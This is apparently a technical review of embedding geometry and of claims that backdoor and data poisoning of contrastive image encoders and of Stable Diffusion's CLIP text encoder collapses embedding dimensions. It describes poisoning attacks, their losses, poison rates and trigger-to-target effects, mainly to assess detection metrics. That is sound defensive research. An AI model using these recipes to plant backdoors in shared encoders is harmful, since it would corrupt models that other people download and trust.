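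*Compression Hacking* (Zang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) argues that anisotropy harms language models. It compares the eigenvalue spectra of 18 models with their scores on factuality, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. A common measure of how far a model compresses its inputs, −½ Σ log λₖ, correlated only weakly with these scores, at 0.445. Tiny eigenvalues dominate this measure because the logarithm of a number near zero is large and negative. Weighting each logarithm by its eigenvalue, which gives −Σ λₖ log λₖ, raised the correlation to 0.917. If the eigenvalues add up to 1, the weighted sum is the logarithm of the effective rank, so the more capable models tended to have more evenly spread variance.

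But another of their measures seems to support the opposite conclusion. It divides the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue by the original compression score, so it rises with anisotropy at a given level of compression. Its correlation with capability was 0.926. The 18 models differ in size, training data and architecture, and within the three model families the weighted measure had lower correlations of 0.66 to 0.83. These results make it hard to conclude that anisotropy itself made any model worse.

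### Tasks that need few directions

An encoder needs only one direction to separate favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. If it placed all the favourable reviews near one point and all the unfavourable ones near another, its embeddings would be almost one-dimensional and a classifier would work perfectly. But a search engine couldn't use those embeddings, because it has to tell one favourable review from another. Bernas and colleagues cite work by Timothee Mickus and others arguing that fully isotropic embeddings can conflict with clusters and linear classification. They also cite *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, which found that preserving or increasing anisotropy during training can improve performance.

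Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, measured how much performance on different tasks depends on the number of embedding dimensions. They tested text encoders that receive an instruction along with the text, such as a request to classify it, and some simpler encoders. They repeated the tasks with only the first few dimensions of each embedding. The trends were similar when they chose dimensions at random or reduced them with PCA instead.

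In classification, the encoder gte-Qwen2 lost little accuracy when its embeddings were cut from 3,584 dimensions to 8. With only 2, it scored 76.34, slightly more than the 75.69 that the smaller encoder E5-large achieved with all 1,024. This is less surprising given that four of the five classification datasets have just two classes. In clustering, gte-Qwen2 lost about 0.8 points at 128 dimensions, while E5-large lost about 13. Search and judging how similar two sentences are in meaning were more sensitive to the cuts for every model, although gte-Qwen2 lost only about 1.5 points in search at 512 dimensions.

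Tsukagoshi and Sasano also embedded the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts with different instructions. The table shows the results for gte-Qwen2 and for Nomic, a smaller encoder that uses short prefixes instead of full instructions. IsoScore, a measure from Rudman and colleagues, approaches 1 when variance is equal in all directions.

| Intended task | Intrinsic dimension, gte-Qwen2 | IsoScore, gte-Qwen2 | Intrinsic dimension, Nomic | IsoScore, Nomic |
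|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 22.02 | 0.0052 | 27.75 | 0.1556 |
| Clustering | 10.78 | 0.0058 | 26.25 | 0.1362 |
| Search query | 31.90 | 0.0779 | 34.74 | 0.2112 |
| Search document | 35.94 | 0.0813 | 33.78 | 0.1930 |
| Sentence similarity | 38.47 | 0.0784 | 32.84 | 0.2127 |

Changing the instruction from search to classification lowered gte-Qwen2's IsoScore by a factor of about 15. The weights and texts were the same, so the drop was not caused by damage to the encoder. The variance of its embeddings was concentrated on fewer directions because the classification instruction called for fewer distinctions. Gte-Qwen2 also had a much lower IsoScore than Nomic in every row.

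This matters for image generators because their prompts require fine distinctions. A text encoder that could only tell animals from buildings would do well on a coarse classification test but would be little help in drawing a grey cat on a red sofa. A conditioning encoder's task is closer to search and sentence similarity than to classification, so losing a dimension is more likely to matter for it than the classification results suggest.

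### Low rank without worse performance

Comparing finished models doesn't show whether a low rank causes poor performance or merely accompanies it. To test this, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small language models for *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. The models had 4 million to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and were trained on between 8 billion and 128 billion tokens. They varied the batch size, learning rate and weight decay (which pulls weights towards zero). They mainly measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which turns the network's final vector into a score for every token. This matrix is a set of weights, so its rank isn't the rank of the embeddings.

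Models with a higher effective rank generally predicted text better, but there were many exceptions. Among the 28-million-parameter models, some with nearly the same prediction error had effective ranks ranging from about 40% to 80% of the maximum. Training settings explain much of this variation. Larger batches consistently raised the effective rank, but the prediction error fell only up to a certain batch size and then rose. Stronger weight decay also raised the rank, yet the smallest models performed best with weak weight decay. Keeping the learning rate higher at the end of training preserved rank but made predictions worse.

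Kulkarni and colleagues also revisited a case that earlier researchers had blamed on low rank. The small model Pythia-14M gets worse at predicting text late in training, and its effective rank drops sharply at the same time. They trained a model with the same configuration except for one difference in how it arranges attention, and neither its performance nor its rank collapsed. When they trained it on less text with smaller batches, its rank fell much further, but its performance still didn't deteriorate. Low rank was therefore not enough to cause the failure, though the suddenness of Pythia's drop may matter.

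Low rank did hurt performance when the weights were stored at lower numerical precision to save memory. Some of the smallest models had performed well despite an extremely low effective rank, but they lost much of their ability after this compression, possibly because rounding erased their weak directions. Concentration can therefore cause harm that appears only when a model is used in a new way.

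The final-layer embeddings varied less with the training settings than the unembedding matrix did, and their geometry didn't reliably predict performance either. All these models are tiny by current standards, and the training settings had less influence on the rank in the larger ones, so the effects may not be the same size in a modern text encoder.

High cosine similarity can also coexist with useful information. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) examined Mamba-130M, a language model that uses a running summary of the text, called its state, instead of attention. The states for different sentences had an average cosine of 0.9999. A small classifier meant to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using these states put all 1,043 test sentences in the same class. Wagh and Singh conclude that its input was effectively constant.

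Their other results don't fit this conclusion. The same kind of state gave 79.0% accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews, compared with roughly 50% from guessing, although they ran that test only once. Vectors from a later point in the network also had an average cosine of 0.9999, yet they allowed some detection of ungrammatical sentences. The small differences between the vectors evidently still carried information, even if the classifier couldn't always use it.

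How much a shared direction matters depends on how the embeddings are used. A classifier can learn to subtract a constant vector and amplify what remains, but a cosine similarity search can't remove that vector unless someone centres the embeddings first. In Wagh and Singh's test of sentence similarity, which used raw cosines, all the Mamba vectors did poorly. But RoBERTa, a BERT-like encoder, reached a correlation of 0.650 with human ratings when they averaged its token vectors, despite an average cosine of 0.984.

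### Choosing a baseline

A low effective rank therefore doesn't show that an encoder is damaged, let alone that someone has tampered with it. Ordinary training or a change of instruction can produce one. A high average cosine similarity is no better evidence, since healthy language models often have one.

Comparing a suspect encoder with its clean original avoids the differences in architecture, width and original training that complicated the comparison of 260 image models. This baseline also suits image generators, because the image network was trained with one particular text encoder. During that training, the network can adapt to a shared mean or steep spectrum already present in the encoder's output, but not to changes made to the encoder afterwards.

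Kulkarni and colleagues advise comparing geometric measures only between models with matched training settings. In a poisoning experiment, the harmlessly fine-tuned controls should therefore use the attacker's batch size, weight decay and learning rate. But someone who downloads an encoder from a stranger usually doesn't know these settings. If its rank is lower than the original encoder's, that would be a reason to test it further but not proof of an attack.

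## How could poisoning make a neighbourhood lose dimensions?

A backdoor attack controls where the model embeds inputs that contain the trigger. The mathematical argument that poisoning causes collapse covers only those inputs. If nearby inputs without the trigger lose dimensions, that is a side effect and needs a separate explanation.

### Inputs that contain the trigger

Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, analyse attacks that move the embeddings of triggered images into a target class. They start with an attacker who controls training and adds this term to the usual contrastive loss:

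alignment loss = average of 1 − cos(v, u)

Here v is the embedding of an ordinary image with the trigger added, and u is the embedding of a reference image, a clean picture of the target class. The vector u has length 1. Training picks a reference image at random for each triggered image.

They then split v into a part along u and a part at right angles to it:

v = αu + v⊥, with α = v·u

cos(v, u) = α / √(α² + ‖v⊥‖²)

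Chen and colleagues take two objectives from this formula. Raising α aligns the triggered image with the target, and shrinking v⊥ removes whatever else the image contains, such as the features that identify a panda. They call the second effect dimensional collapse and suggest that earlier data-poisoning attacks were weaker because they lacked it.

But these are one objective. If v also has length 1, then α² + ‖v⊥‖² = 1, so neither term can change without the other. Here α is the cosine of the angle between v and u, and ‖v⊥‖ is its sine. At 60 degrees α is 0.5 and ‖v⊥‖² is 0.75, and at 10 degrees they are 0.98 and 0.03. Chen and colleagues conclude from the gradients that training pushes α towards infinity, but α cannot exceed 1 when v has length 1. For vectors of any length, the loss depends only on the angle. If v initially points away from u, the loss at first falls as v⊥ grows, because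 v must pass through a right angle to u before lining up with it.

Because triggered images are paired with references at random, they all have the same best position. If a triggered image's embedding v has length 1, its loss averaged over the references is 1 − v·ū, where ū is the mean reference embedding. This loss is smallest when v points along ū, whichever image the attacker added the trigger to. With two references at right angles, the best position is halfway between them, and the average loss can't fall below 0.29 unless the references move closer together.

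Minimising the alignment loss should therefore cause complete collapse of the triggered images' embeddings, not dimensional collapse. Dimensional collapse could occur only before the embeddings are scaled to length 1, because cosine similarity ignores length and the unscaled embeddings could still lie at different distances along a line from the origin.

The prediction is weaker for a second version of the attack, in which a triggered image and a reference form a positive pair in the ordinary contrastive loss. That loss also pushes triggered images away from each other. The limiting formula from Wang and Isola gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose triggered images are 0.5% of the data and all sit at one point, at right angles to nearly everything else. With a temperature τ of 0.5, their repulsion adds about 0.03 to the loss of each, while aligning with the reference lowers it by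 2, so they should still merge. With τ = 0.1, repulsion would add 4.7 and alignment would subtract 10. The loss would then be lower if the triggered images formed a loose cluster, with cosines of about 0.6 to one another.

For text encoders, the prediction depends on the type of backdoor, and Struppek and colleagues describe two. In a target prompt attack, every triggered prompt should match the clean embedding of one fixed text, so they should all collapse to a point. Struppek and colleagues measure success partly by how much more similar prompts become to each other when the trigger is added. In a target attribute attack, each triggered prompt should match the clean embedding of its own text with an attribute inserted. For example, triggered prompts for a cat and a bridge should match the clean embeddings of prompts for a black-and-white cat and a black-and-white bridge. A perfect attribute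 attack would leave the triggered prompts as varied as those clean prompts. Chen and Zhu used the attribute version when they tested this attack, so its loss gives no reason to expect a collapse even among triggered prompts.

### Why inputs without the trigger move at all

Attackers who control training usually try to keep the embeddings of clean inputs unchanged. *BadEncoder* (2021), the source of the alignment loss, includes two terms that Chen and colleagues leave out of their simplified version. One keeps the reference images close to their clean embeddings, and the other does the same for ordinary images. Struppek and colleagues use a similar term for ordinary prompts. These terms are smallest when the embeddings of clean inputs don't change direction. A sufficiently flexible network could satisfy every term at once, because adding the trigger to an input makes it a different input.

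An attacker who can only insert data into someone else's training set can't add such terms to the loss, so only the contrastive loss on the remaining images shapes the untriggered embeddings. That loss doesn't reward flattening a neighbourhood either, so any flattening has to come from the way the network generalises.

Generalisation happens because all inputs share the same weights. If training takes a small step on input a, the output for another input b changes by about

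−η K(b, a) G(a)

where η is the learning rate and G(a) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output for a. The matrix K(b, a) multiplies the gradients of the two outputs with respect to the weights. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022), which derives a formula of this kind for classifiers, explains that K is large when those gradients point in similar directions. K can change during training, but *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites evidence that the relative influence of one input on another stays roughly stable when a language model is fine-tuned.

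The same expansion works for an encoder, with the embedding as the output. As a style attack moves triggered prompts towards black-and-white photographs, the network probably starts to process them more like the prompt "grayscale photo", so further training on the triggered prompts moves that prompt too. The term that holds clean prompts in place could correct this, but only if the attacker's sample of ordinary captions includes enough prompts like "grayscale photo".

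This also suggests why drift might be low-rank. If K were a single number times the identity matrix, each step would move every neighbour in the same direction, G(a), by different amounts. If G(a) were also similar for all triggered inputs, the total drift would be close to rank one. In a real network, K can turn G(a) in a different direction for each neighbour, so low rank is plausible but not guaranteed.

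### A local model of drift

Chen and Zhu describe the result of this process without modelling the training steps. They write Δ(x) for the drift of input x and approximate it near an anchor x₀, a prompt close to the attacker's target:

Δ(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δ(x₀) + Jδ

J is a Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the drift changes as the input moves away from the anchor. Chen and Zhu argue that the anchor barely moves, because the attack pulls triggered inputs towards it while the preservation term holds clean inputs still. They say the surrounding embeddings "must accommodate the convergence of backdoored samples", so the Jδ term dominates.

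That argument has gaps. Points can gather at one spot in a space with hundreds of dimensions without pushing their neighbours aside. The loss used by Struppek and colleagues also doesn't give the target any special protection. It takes the target embedding from a frozen copy of the clean encoder, so the poisoned encoder's embedding of the same text can move as freely as that of any other clean prompt. *BadEncoder* does protect its references. Whether the target has this protection hardly affects the shape of the neighbourhood, because a movement shared by the anchor and all its neighbours only shifts the whole group.

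Chen and Zhu subtract any such shared movement in both of their metrics. Their sensitivity ratio compares differences in drift with differences between clean embeddings f(x), over M neighbours:

S(x₀) = (1/M) Σᵢ ‖Δ(xᵢ) − Δ(x₀)‖ / (‖f(xᵢ) − f(x₀)‖ + ε)

The constant ε prevents division by zero. A ratio of 1 means that a typical neighbour's drift differs from the anchor's by as much as the two points' clean embeddings differ. The second metric is EVR@k, computed from the squared singular values of the matrix whose rows are the vectors Δ(xᵢ) − Δ(x₀).

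Neither metric can distinguish a neighbourhood that expands from one that collapses. Text has no infinitesimal steps, so in practice Chen and Zhu swap words and measure the size of each step in the clean embedding space. If c is the clean displacement from the anchor to a neighbour, and J acts on c, the poisoned displacement is

p ≈ c + Jc = (I + J)c

Along a direction where J multiplies by −1, the drift cancels the clean displacement and the neighbourhood loses that dimension. Along a direction where J multiplies by +1, the neighbourhood doubles in width. The sensitivity ratio uses only lengths, and EVR@k uses squared singular values, so each has the same value in both cases.

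### Does low-rank drift flatten a neighbourhood?

Chen and Zhu interpret low-rank drift as a "systematic narrowing of representational degrees of freedom" and link it to the shrinking v⊥ in the alignment loss. For most neighbourhoods, however, low-rank drift limits how many dimensions can be lost. Let the rows of C, P and D be the differences from the anchor in clean embeddings, poisoned embeddings and drift. Because the rank of a sum can't exceed the sum of the ranks, rank(P) ≥ rank(C) − rank(D) holds for these differences, as it does for centred embeddings. The neighbourhood can therefore lose at most rank(D) dimensions.

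The spectrum of the drift can be misleading, as two examples show. Both start with a clean neighbourhood that has a variance of 1 along each of four axes. Poisoning triples the spread along one axis in the first example and reduces the spread along three axes to a tenth in the second.

| | Clean | One axis tripled | Three axes shrunk tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variances of the embeddings | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 9, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
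| Total variance | 4 | 12 | 1.03 |
| EVR@1 of the embeddings | 25% | 75% | 97% |
| Effective rank (eigenvalues) | 4 | 2.31 | 1.18 |
| Variances of the drift | – | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.81, 0.81, 0.81 |
| EVR@1 of the drift | – | 100% | 33% |
| EVR@2 of the drift | – | 100% | 67% |
| Spread of the drift relative to the clean spread | – | 1.00 | 0.78 |

Tripling one axis produces a drift of rank one, the most concentrated possible, but the neighbourhood loses no dimensions because its other three axes keep their width. Shrinking three axes reduces the neighbourhood nearly to a line, yet the drift is spread evenly over those axes and is smaller relative to the clean embeddings. Chen and Zhu's two warning signs, which depend only on the drift, are therefore stronger in the case where no dimensions are lost.

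Normalised measures can also mislead. Stretching one axis tenfold instead of threefold gives variances of 100, 1, 1 and 1. Each axis then has the same share of the total variance as in the shrunken neighbourhood, so EVR@1 and effective rank are identical. Only the absolute variances show whether the three small axes have narrowed.

Real drift is never exactly low-rank, but a similar limit applies to approximately low-rank drift. It comes from Weyl's inequalities, which *Eigenvalue Inequalities for Hermitian Matrices* (2021) traces to a simple fact: two subspaces must share a direction if their dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the whole space. For singular values in descending order, the inequalities imply

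σᵢ(P) ≥ σᵢ₊ₖ(C) − σₖ₊₁(D)

Suppose the clean neighbourhood has a standard deviation of 1 along each of 20 axes. Suppose also that the drift has the same total variance, 20, with 90% split equally between two axes and the rest spread evenly over 18 others. The drift then has a standard deviation of 0.33 along each of those 18. By the inequality, the poisoned neighbourhood still has a standard deviation of at least 0.67 along at least 18 axes.

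Only a much larger drift could flatten the same neighbourhood to a line. The drift's two main axes could remove two of the clean directions, and the 10% of its variance outside those axes would have to cancel all the others except the surviving line. That 10% would need to be a variance of at least 17, so the total drift variance would have to be at least 170, which corresponds to a sensitivity ratio of about 2.9. Researchers who report EVR@2 and the sensitivity ratio for the same neighbourhoods can therefore sometimes rule out a collapse, but they can't confirm one.

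If poisoning pulls neighbours towards the target, that doesn't imply a lost dimension either. If every neighbour moves the same fraction of the way, the whole group shrinks evenly and its spectrum keeps its shape. Suppose instead that the target lies 10 units from the centre of the 20-axis neighbourhood, and that each neighbour moves a random fraction of the way, between zero and half. The variance along the target direction rises from 1 to 2.67, and along every other axis it falls to 0.58. EVR@1 rises from 5% to 19% for the embeddings, and is 58% for the drift. A plot would show a streak pointing at the target, but the embeddings would still vary along all 20 axes.

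The important exception is a neighbourhood that had few dimensions to begin with. Suppose its clean variances are 4, 1, 0.01 and 0.01. A rank-one drift with only 0.45 times the clean spread can cancel the variation along the second axis, which raises EVR@1 from 80% to 99.5% and leaves the points nearly on a line.

Chen and Zhu's black-and-white prompts may be close to this case. For a given subject, the six descriptors combine four style terms ("black and white", "black-and-white", "grayscale" and "monochrome") with "photo" or "image". If the effects of the style term and the noun add up, the prompts vary along four directions, and the one for the hyphens is probably tiny. A drift of rank two could remove most of that variation. Chen and Zhu also optionally append random suffixes, such as "cinematic lighting", to each neighbour with a default probability of 0.7. These add further directions,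 but they have nothing to do with style. The rank inequality rules out very little in such a small neighbourhood, so determining whether it collapsed requires comparing the spectra of the clean and poisoned embeddings.

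## Does poisoning collapse the embeddings of contrastive image encoders?

The alignment loss should pull images with the trigger to nearly the same point, and measurements of poisoned image encoders are mostly consistent with this. It is much less certain that clean images resembling the target also lose dimensions, because the main evidence is a single pair of plots.

### Images with the trigger

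Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, which introduces a backdoor detector called DECREE, compared two encoders trained on CIFAR-10, one clean and one with a backdoor. They took 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images and computed the average cosine similarity between their embeddings, with and without the trigger. For embeddings of length 1, the relation between mean cosine and total variance is simple:

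total variance = 1 − ‖z̄‖² ≈ 1 − mean cosine

The last column of the table applies this formula to their figures.

| Encoder | Images | Mean cosine | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Without trigger | 0.2193 | 0.781 |
| Clean | With trigger | 0.2922 | 0.708 |
| Backdoored | Without trigger | 0.2442 | 0.756 |
| Backdoored | With trigger | 0.9904 | 0.010 |

In the backdoored encoder, adding the trigger to the images removed about 99% of the variance of their embeddings. The typical angle between an embedding and the mean direction fell from about 60 degrees to 6. In the clean encoder, the same trigger removed only 9% of the variance, so the shared patch of pixels explains little of the effect.

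This is close to complete collapse, but the figures don't measure how many directions the remaining 1% of the variance occupies. It could lie along a single line or spread evenly over hundreds of axes. In the second case, the embeddings of the triggered images would have moved closer together without losing any dimensions.

Chen and colleagues, whose loss decomposition predicts that triggered images lose everything except the target direction, also examined the geometry of the embeddings. In their attack, Noisy Alignment, the attacker only adds images to someone else's training set. For the main experiment, they added about 650 poisoned images to ImageNet-100, or 0.5% of the data, and trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network with 512 outputs, for 300 epochs. They used MoCo v2, a training method related to SimCLR that takes its negatives from a slowly changing copy of the encoder. A classifier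 built on the trained encoder assigned 84.8% of triggered images to the target class, compared with 97.3% when the attacker could also choose the pairs used in training.

One of Chen and colleagues' plots shows the singular values of the triggered images' embeddings under different versions of the attack. They write in the caption that smaller singular values indicate reduced rank, but that is only true if the values reach zero or shrink by unequal amounts. If 1,024 embeddings had the variances that Feng and colleagues' figures imply, spread evenly over 512 axes, adding the trigger would lower every singular value from 1.2 to 0.14 but leave the rank at 512. Chen and colleagues drew their curves on a logarithmic axis labelled at 1 and 10 and don't report an effective rank for any curve.

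Their other plot shows the triggered images over the course of training. Its colours give the total variance (the trace of the covariance matrix) on a scale labelled from 0.1 to 0.5. They interpret a smaller trace as a stronger collapse in the directions at right angles to the target. But shrinking the embeddings uniformly also lowers the trace, without removing any direction.

The falling trace isn't independent evidence of compression either. The plot's horizontal axis shows how far the embeddings have moved along the target direction, with labels from 0.5 to 0.9. If the embeddings have length 1 and their mean has a component α along that direction, then

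trace ≤ 1 − α²

The trace can therefore be at most 0.75 when α is 0.5 and at most 0.19 when α is 0.9. Moving the embeddings towards the target reduces their variance, whatever else the attack does.

The vertical axis adds little because it shows only one random direction out of the 511 at right angles to the target. A unit vector in a space this large typically has a component of only about 0.04 along a random direction, so the curves would stay near zero even if the triggered images kept most of their original features.

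If the embeddings do have length 1, a trace of 0.1 corresponds to a mean cosine of 0.9. These triggered images would then form a looser cluster than the one Feng and colleagues measured, which is plausible because the contrastive loss also pushes triggered images apart. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this repulsion in CorruptEncoder, an earlier attack whose success rate reached 60–80% within the first 50 to 100 epochs and then often declined. They conjecture that the pressure to spread embeddings evenly gradually weakens the link between the trigger and the target. A measurement taken early in training could therefore show a tighter cluster than one taken at the end.

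### When triggered images don't merge

Putting triggers in the training data isn't enough to make triggered images cluster together. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CIFAR-10 poisoned with two kinds of attack. The poisoned images formed their own cluster when training used the labels, but stayed close to other images of their true class when the networks were trained without labels, using SimCLR.

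This result is only limited evidence about contrastive learning, because both attacks were designed for training with labels. One attack adds a trigger to random images and labels them all as the target class, so removing the labels also removes the only link between the trigger and the target. The other adds the trigger to images that already belong to the target class, so finding them near that class shows only that they didn't separate from the rest of it. Huang and colleagues also suggest that SimCLR's strong augmentation damages the trigger before the network can learn it.

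Their evidence is a set of t-SNE plots, which don't preserve distances. The plots can show which class an image lies near, but not how much variance a group has or how many dimensions it spans.

Attacks designed for contrastive learning also vary widely. In Chen and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet-100 with MoCo v2, the weakest attack caused only 1.1% of triggered images to be classified as the target class, so its triggered images probably did not collapse onto the target. *DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) includes a PCA plot showing triggered images well apart from clean ones under the BadEncoder attack, but it also presents a newer attack designed to avoid this separation.

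### Can overall measures reveal damage near the target?

The stronger claim is that poisoning also compresses the embeddings of clean images whose content is close to the target. Accuracy on clean images shows little sign of damage. The encoder poisoned with Noisy Alignment reached 68.3% on ImageNet-100, and encoders poisoned with four rival attacks reached between 67.6% and 68.4%. Chen and colleagues describe these results as comparable to those of clean encoders.

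In one exception, on CIFAR-10 with MoCo v2, clean accuracy was 66.5% under the version of the attack in which the attacker chooses the training pairs, compared with 79.0% to 82.8% under the other attacks. The same version caused no such drop with three other training methods, so this may be a failed training run rather than a typical effect of poisoning.

Average accuracy could easily hide damage to a few related classes. If poisoning lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on each of five bird classes, overall accuracy on 100 classes would fall by only half a point, which is less than the spread between the attacks.

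Attacking several classes at once should make such damage easier to see. Chen and colleagues did this with SimSiam, a method that doesn't use negative pairs. Clean accuracy was 66.5% with one target and 65.6% or 65.9% with four. We would expect a drop if the neighbourhood of every target were damaged, but this one is small enough to be ordinary variation between training runs.

The mean cosine is no more sensitive. In Feng and colleagues' table, the untriggered images had a mean cosine of 0.2442 in the backdoored encoder and 0.2193 in the clean one. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so pairs within any one class make up about 1% of all pairs. Merging all the target-class images into a single point would therefore raise the overall mean by at most about 0.01. The actual rise was 0.025, so something else must have contributed, but one encoder of each kind isn't enough to tell what. Measuring the neighbourhood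 requires embedding many images from it.

### The lorikeet experiment

Chen and Zhu examined the neighbourhood of a target class, lorikeets (a kind of parrot). They poisoned encoders using Noisy Alignment in its default configuration, then compared them with clean encoders on untriggered images of lorikeets, other birds and unrelated things.

Because separately trained encoders can differ by a rotation, Chen and Zhu used Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation that best lays one set of points over another. They fitted it to the unrelated images and then scored the drift of every image as

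drift score = 1 − cos(clean embedding, poisoned embedding)

The other birds drifted more than the unrelated images, and slightly more than the lorikeets themselves. Chen and Zhu call the second result "an apparent puzzle". Their explanation is that the attack pulls poisoned images towards a fixed target, so the deformation affects the target's neighbours.

But unlike BadEncoder, this attack does nothing to hold the embeddings of target images in place. The contrastive loss pulls both members of a pair towards each other, so the embeddings of lorikeet images can move towards those of triggered images, as well as the other way round.

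The alignment method is a bigger problem, because it can create the same pattern without any poisoning. Suppose the second encoder is an exact rotated copy of the first, both have 512 outputs, and a researcher fits the rotation to 100 unrelated images. Those images span at most 100 directions, so the fit will be perfect within that span and arbitrary outside it. If half of a bird embedding's squared length lies outside the span, its drift score will be about 0.5, while every unrelated image will score 0. The features that distinguish one bird from another are likely to lie in directions where the embeddings of unrelated images have only small components.

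A large and varied set of unrelated images would reduce this error, as long as the researcher tested the fit on held-out images. Chen and Zhu don't say how many images they used or whether they held any out. The simplest check would be to run the same analysis on two clean encoders trained from different random starting weights. If birds drifted more than unrelated images between those encoders too, poisoning would not be needed to explain the result.

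Chen and Zhu use two PCA plots to argue that the bird embeddings lost dimensions, which even a real difference in drift wouldn't show. They describe the clean encoder's embeddings as diffuse, and report that the poisoned encoder's bird embeddings lie close to a line pointing towards the target, with much less variance along the other axes.

The plots may show a real collapse, but the paper doesn't give the numbers needed to confirm it. It reports no explained variance or effective rank for either plot, and no total variance for the birds. Its text doesn't specify whether the two plots use the same principal axes and scale. If each plot's scale adjusts to fit its data, a cloud that only grew longer would also look thinner.

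Chen and Zhu report only one comparison, with one target class. They used a harmlessly fine-tuned encoder as a reference in one of their image-generator tests, but had no equivalent control for the lorikeets.

A good control encoder would use the same training settings and the same added images, but with the triggers removed. Every poisoned image includes a picture of the target class, lorikeets. ImageNet-100 has about 1,300 photographs per class, so 650 poisoned images increase the number of pictures containing a lorikeet by about half. Training on more lorikeets could change how an encoder arranges birds, even without triggers.

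The contrastive loss is another reason to expect the bird embeddings to keep their dimensions. About 99.5% of the training images are clean, and the loss pushes the embedding of each bird photograph away from all the others. If the bird embeddings flattened into a line, many would move closer together and their loss would rise. Contrastive encoders lose some dimensions even on clean data, so this pressure doesn't prevent all collapse, but it would act against a flattened neighbourhood for all 300 epochs.

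A more direct test would compare the full eigenvalue spectra for the same bird images across several clean, control and poisoned encoders, which doesn't require Procrustes alignment. If poisoning causes dimensional collapse, the smaller eigenvalues should fall in absolute terms in the poisoned encoders but not in the controls. Without those spectra, the lorikeet plots are weak evidence that the neighbours lost dimensions.

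### Poisoning meant to ruin the whole encoder

Some poisoning has no trigger or target and is meant to make the encoder useless for every task. One purpose is to stop companies from training on people's photographs without permission. *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (He, Zha and Katabi, 2022) made imperceptible changes to every training image in CIFAR-10. This lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier on SimCLR's embeddings from 91.8% to 44.9%. Random noise limited to the same size lowered it only to 90.4%.

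The poisoned encoder also failed to learn features that are useful for images in general. When He and colleagues used it to train new classifiers on clean images from other datasets, accuracy fell from 47.2% to 16.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 78.2% to 43.1% on STL-10.

These attacks need far more poisoned data than backdoor attacks do. The table compares training on a mixture of poisoned and clean images with training on the clean images alone.

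| Share of images poisoned | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, clean images only |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44.9% | – |
| 90% | 59.1% | 70.6% |
| 80% | 72.2% | 78.6% |
| 50% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| 20% | 88.1% | 87.9% |
| 5% | 89.6% | 89.5% |

Including poisoned images made almost no difference when they made up a fifth of the images or fewer. Backdoor poisons work differently, so these figures don't carry over directly, but they are some evidence that poisoning 0.5% of the images would not disturb an encoder's whole embedding space.

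He and colleagues found that the drop to 44.9% occurred because the encoder learned to match two views of a poisoned image by the added noise instead of the content, not because the embeddings had collapsed. They tracked alignment and uniformity, the two parts of the contrastive loss, while SimCLR trained on a version of the poison that adds the same change to every image in a class. The cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between two views of a poisoned image was always close to 0, while the distance between two views of a clean image, which has no noise to match, could be as large as 1.

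Those large distances rule out complete collapse but not dimensional collapse, because points on a circle can be just as far apart.

The uniformity loss wouldn't settle the question either. It is usually defined as the logarithm of the average of exp(−2‖x − y‖²) over pairs of embeddings x and y. It is 0 if all the embeddings are identical, about −3.94 if they spread evenly over a sphere in 128 dimensions, and about −3.80 if they spread evenly over only 40 of those dimensions. An encoder could therefore lose more than two-thirds of its dimensions while the loss rose by only 0.14. An encoder could also have a high effective rank on the poisoned training images but be of little use for recognising what is in a photograph. This could happen if the added noise differs enough between images and the encoder responds mainly to the noise, which would spread the embeddings over many directions.

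## Does poisoning a diffusion model's text encoder compress nearby prompts?

Poisoning a text encoder can move the embeddings of prompts close to the attacker's target, even when those prompts don't contain the trigger. If the target is a visual style, the resulting pictures also match the prompts less well. But the main study of this effect, by Chen and Zhu, doesn't measure whether the embeddings lose dimensions. Its PCA results describe the drift, which is each prompt's poisoned embedding minus its clean embedding.

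### How far nearby prompts move

Chen and Zhu poisoned the CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4 using an attack that Struppek and colleagues introduced in 2022. They used the version that adds an attribute to any prompt containing the trigger. In separate runs, the attribute was a black-and-white style, a blurry style or a dog. They left the image network unchanged, so any difference in the pictures had to come from the text encoder.

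The test of the black-and-white attack used 120 target-related prompts, which combined 20 subjects, such as a woman, a lake and a robot, with six descriptors, such as "grayscale photo". The 120 control prompts used neutral descriptors instead, such as "studio photo". For the dog attack, the target-related prompts used 20 breed names and other words for dogs. None of these prompts contained the trigger.

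They then gave each prompt a Semantic Drift Score, which is 1 minus the cosine between its clean and poisoned embeddings, the same formula they used for the lorikeet images. The score is 0 if the two embeddings point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Here they didn't have to rotate one set of embeddings onto the other, because the poisoned encoder started from the clean encoder's weights.

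On average, the target-related prompts drifted 9.43 times as much as the controls in the black-and-white attack, 3.17 times as much in the blurry attack and 1.50 times as much in the dog attack. In the black-and-white attack, the whole set of prompts drifted, not just a few outliers. Prompts that did contain the trigger drifted furthest, which is the attack's intended effect.

These ratios don't show how large the drift was. For ordinary captions, Struppek and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.98 between clean and poisoned embeddings, a drift score of 0.02 and an angle of about 11 degrees. If Chen and Zhu's controls drifted by that much, the ratio of 9.43 would give their black-and-white prompts a mean score of about 0.19, or an angle of about 36 degrees. If the controls hardly moved, the same ratio could describe a very small change.

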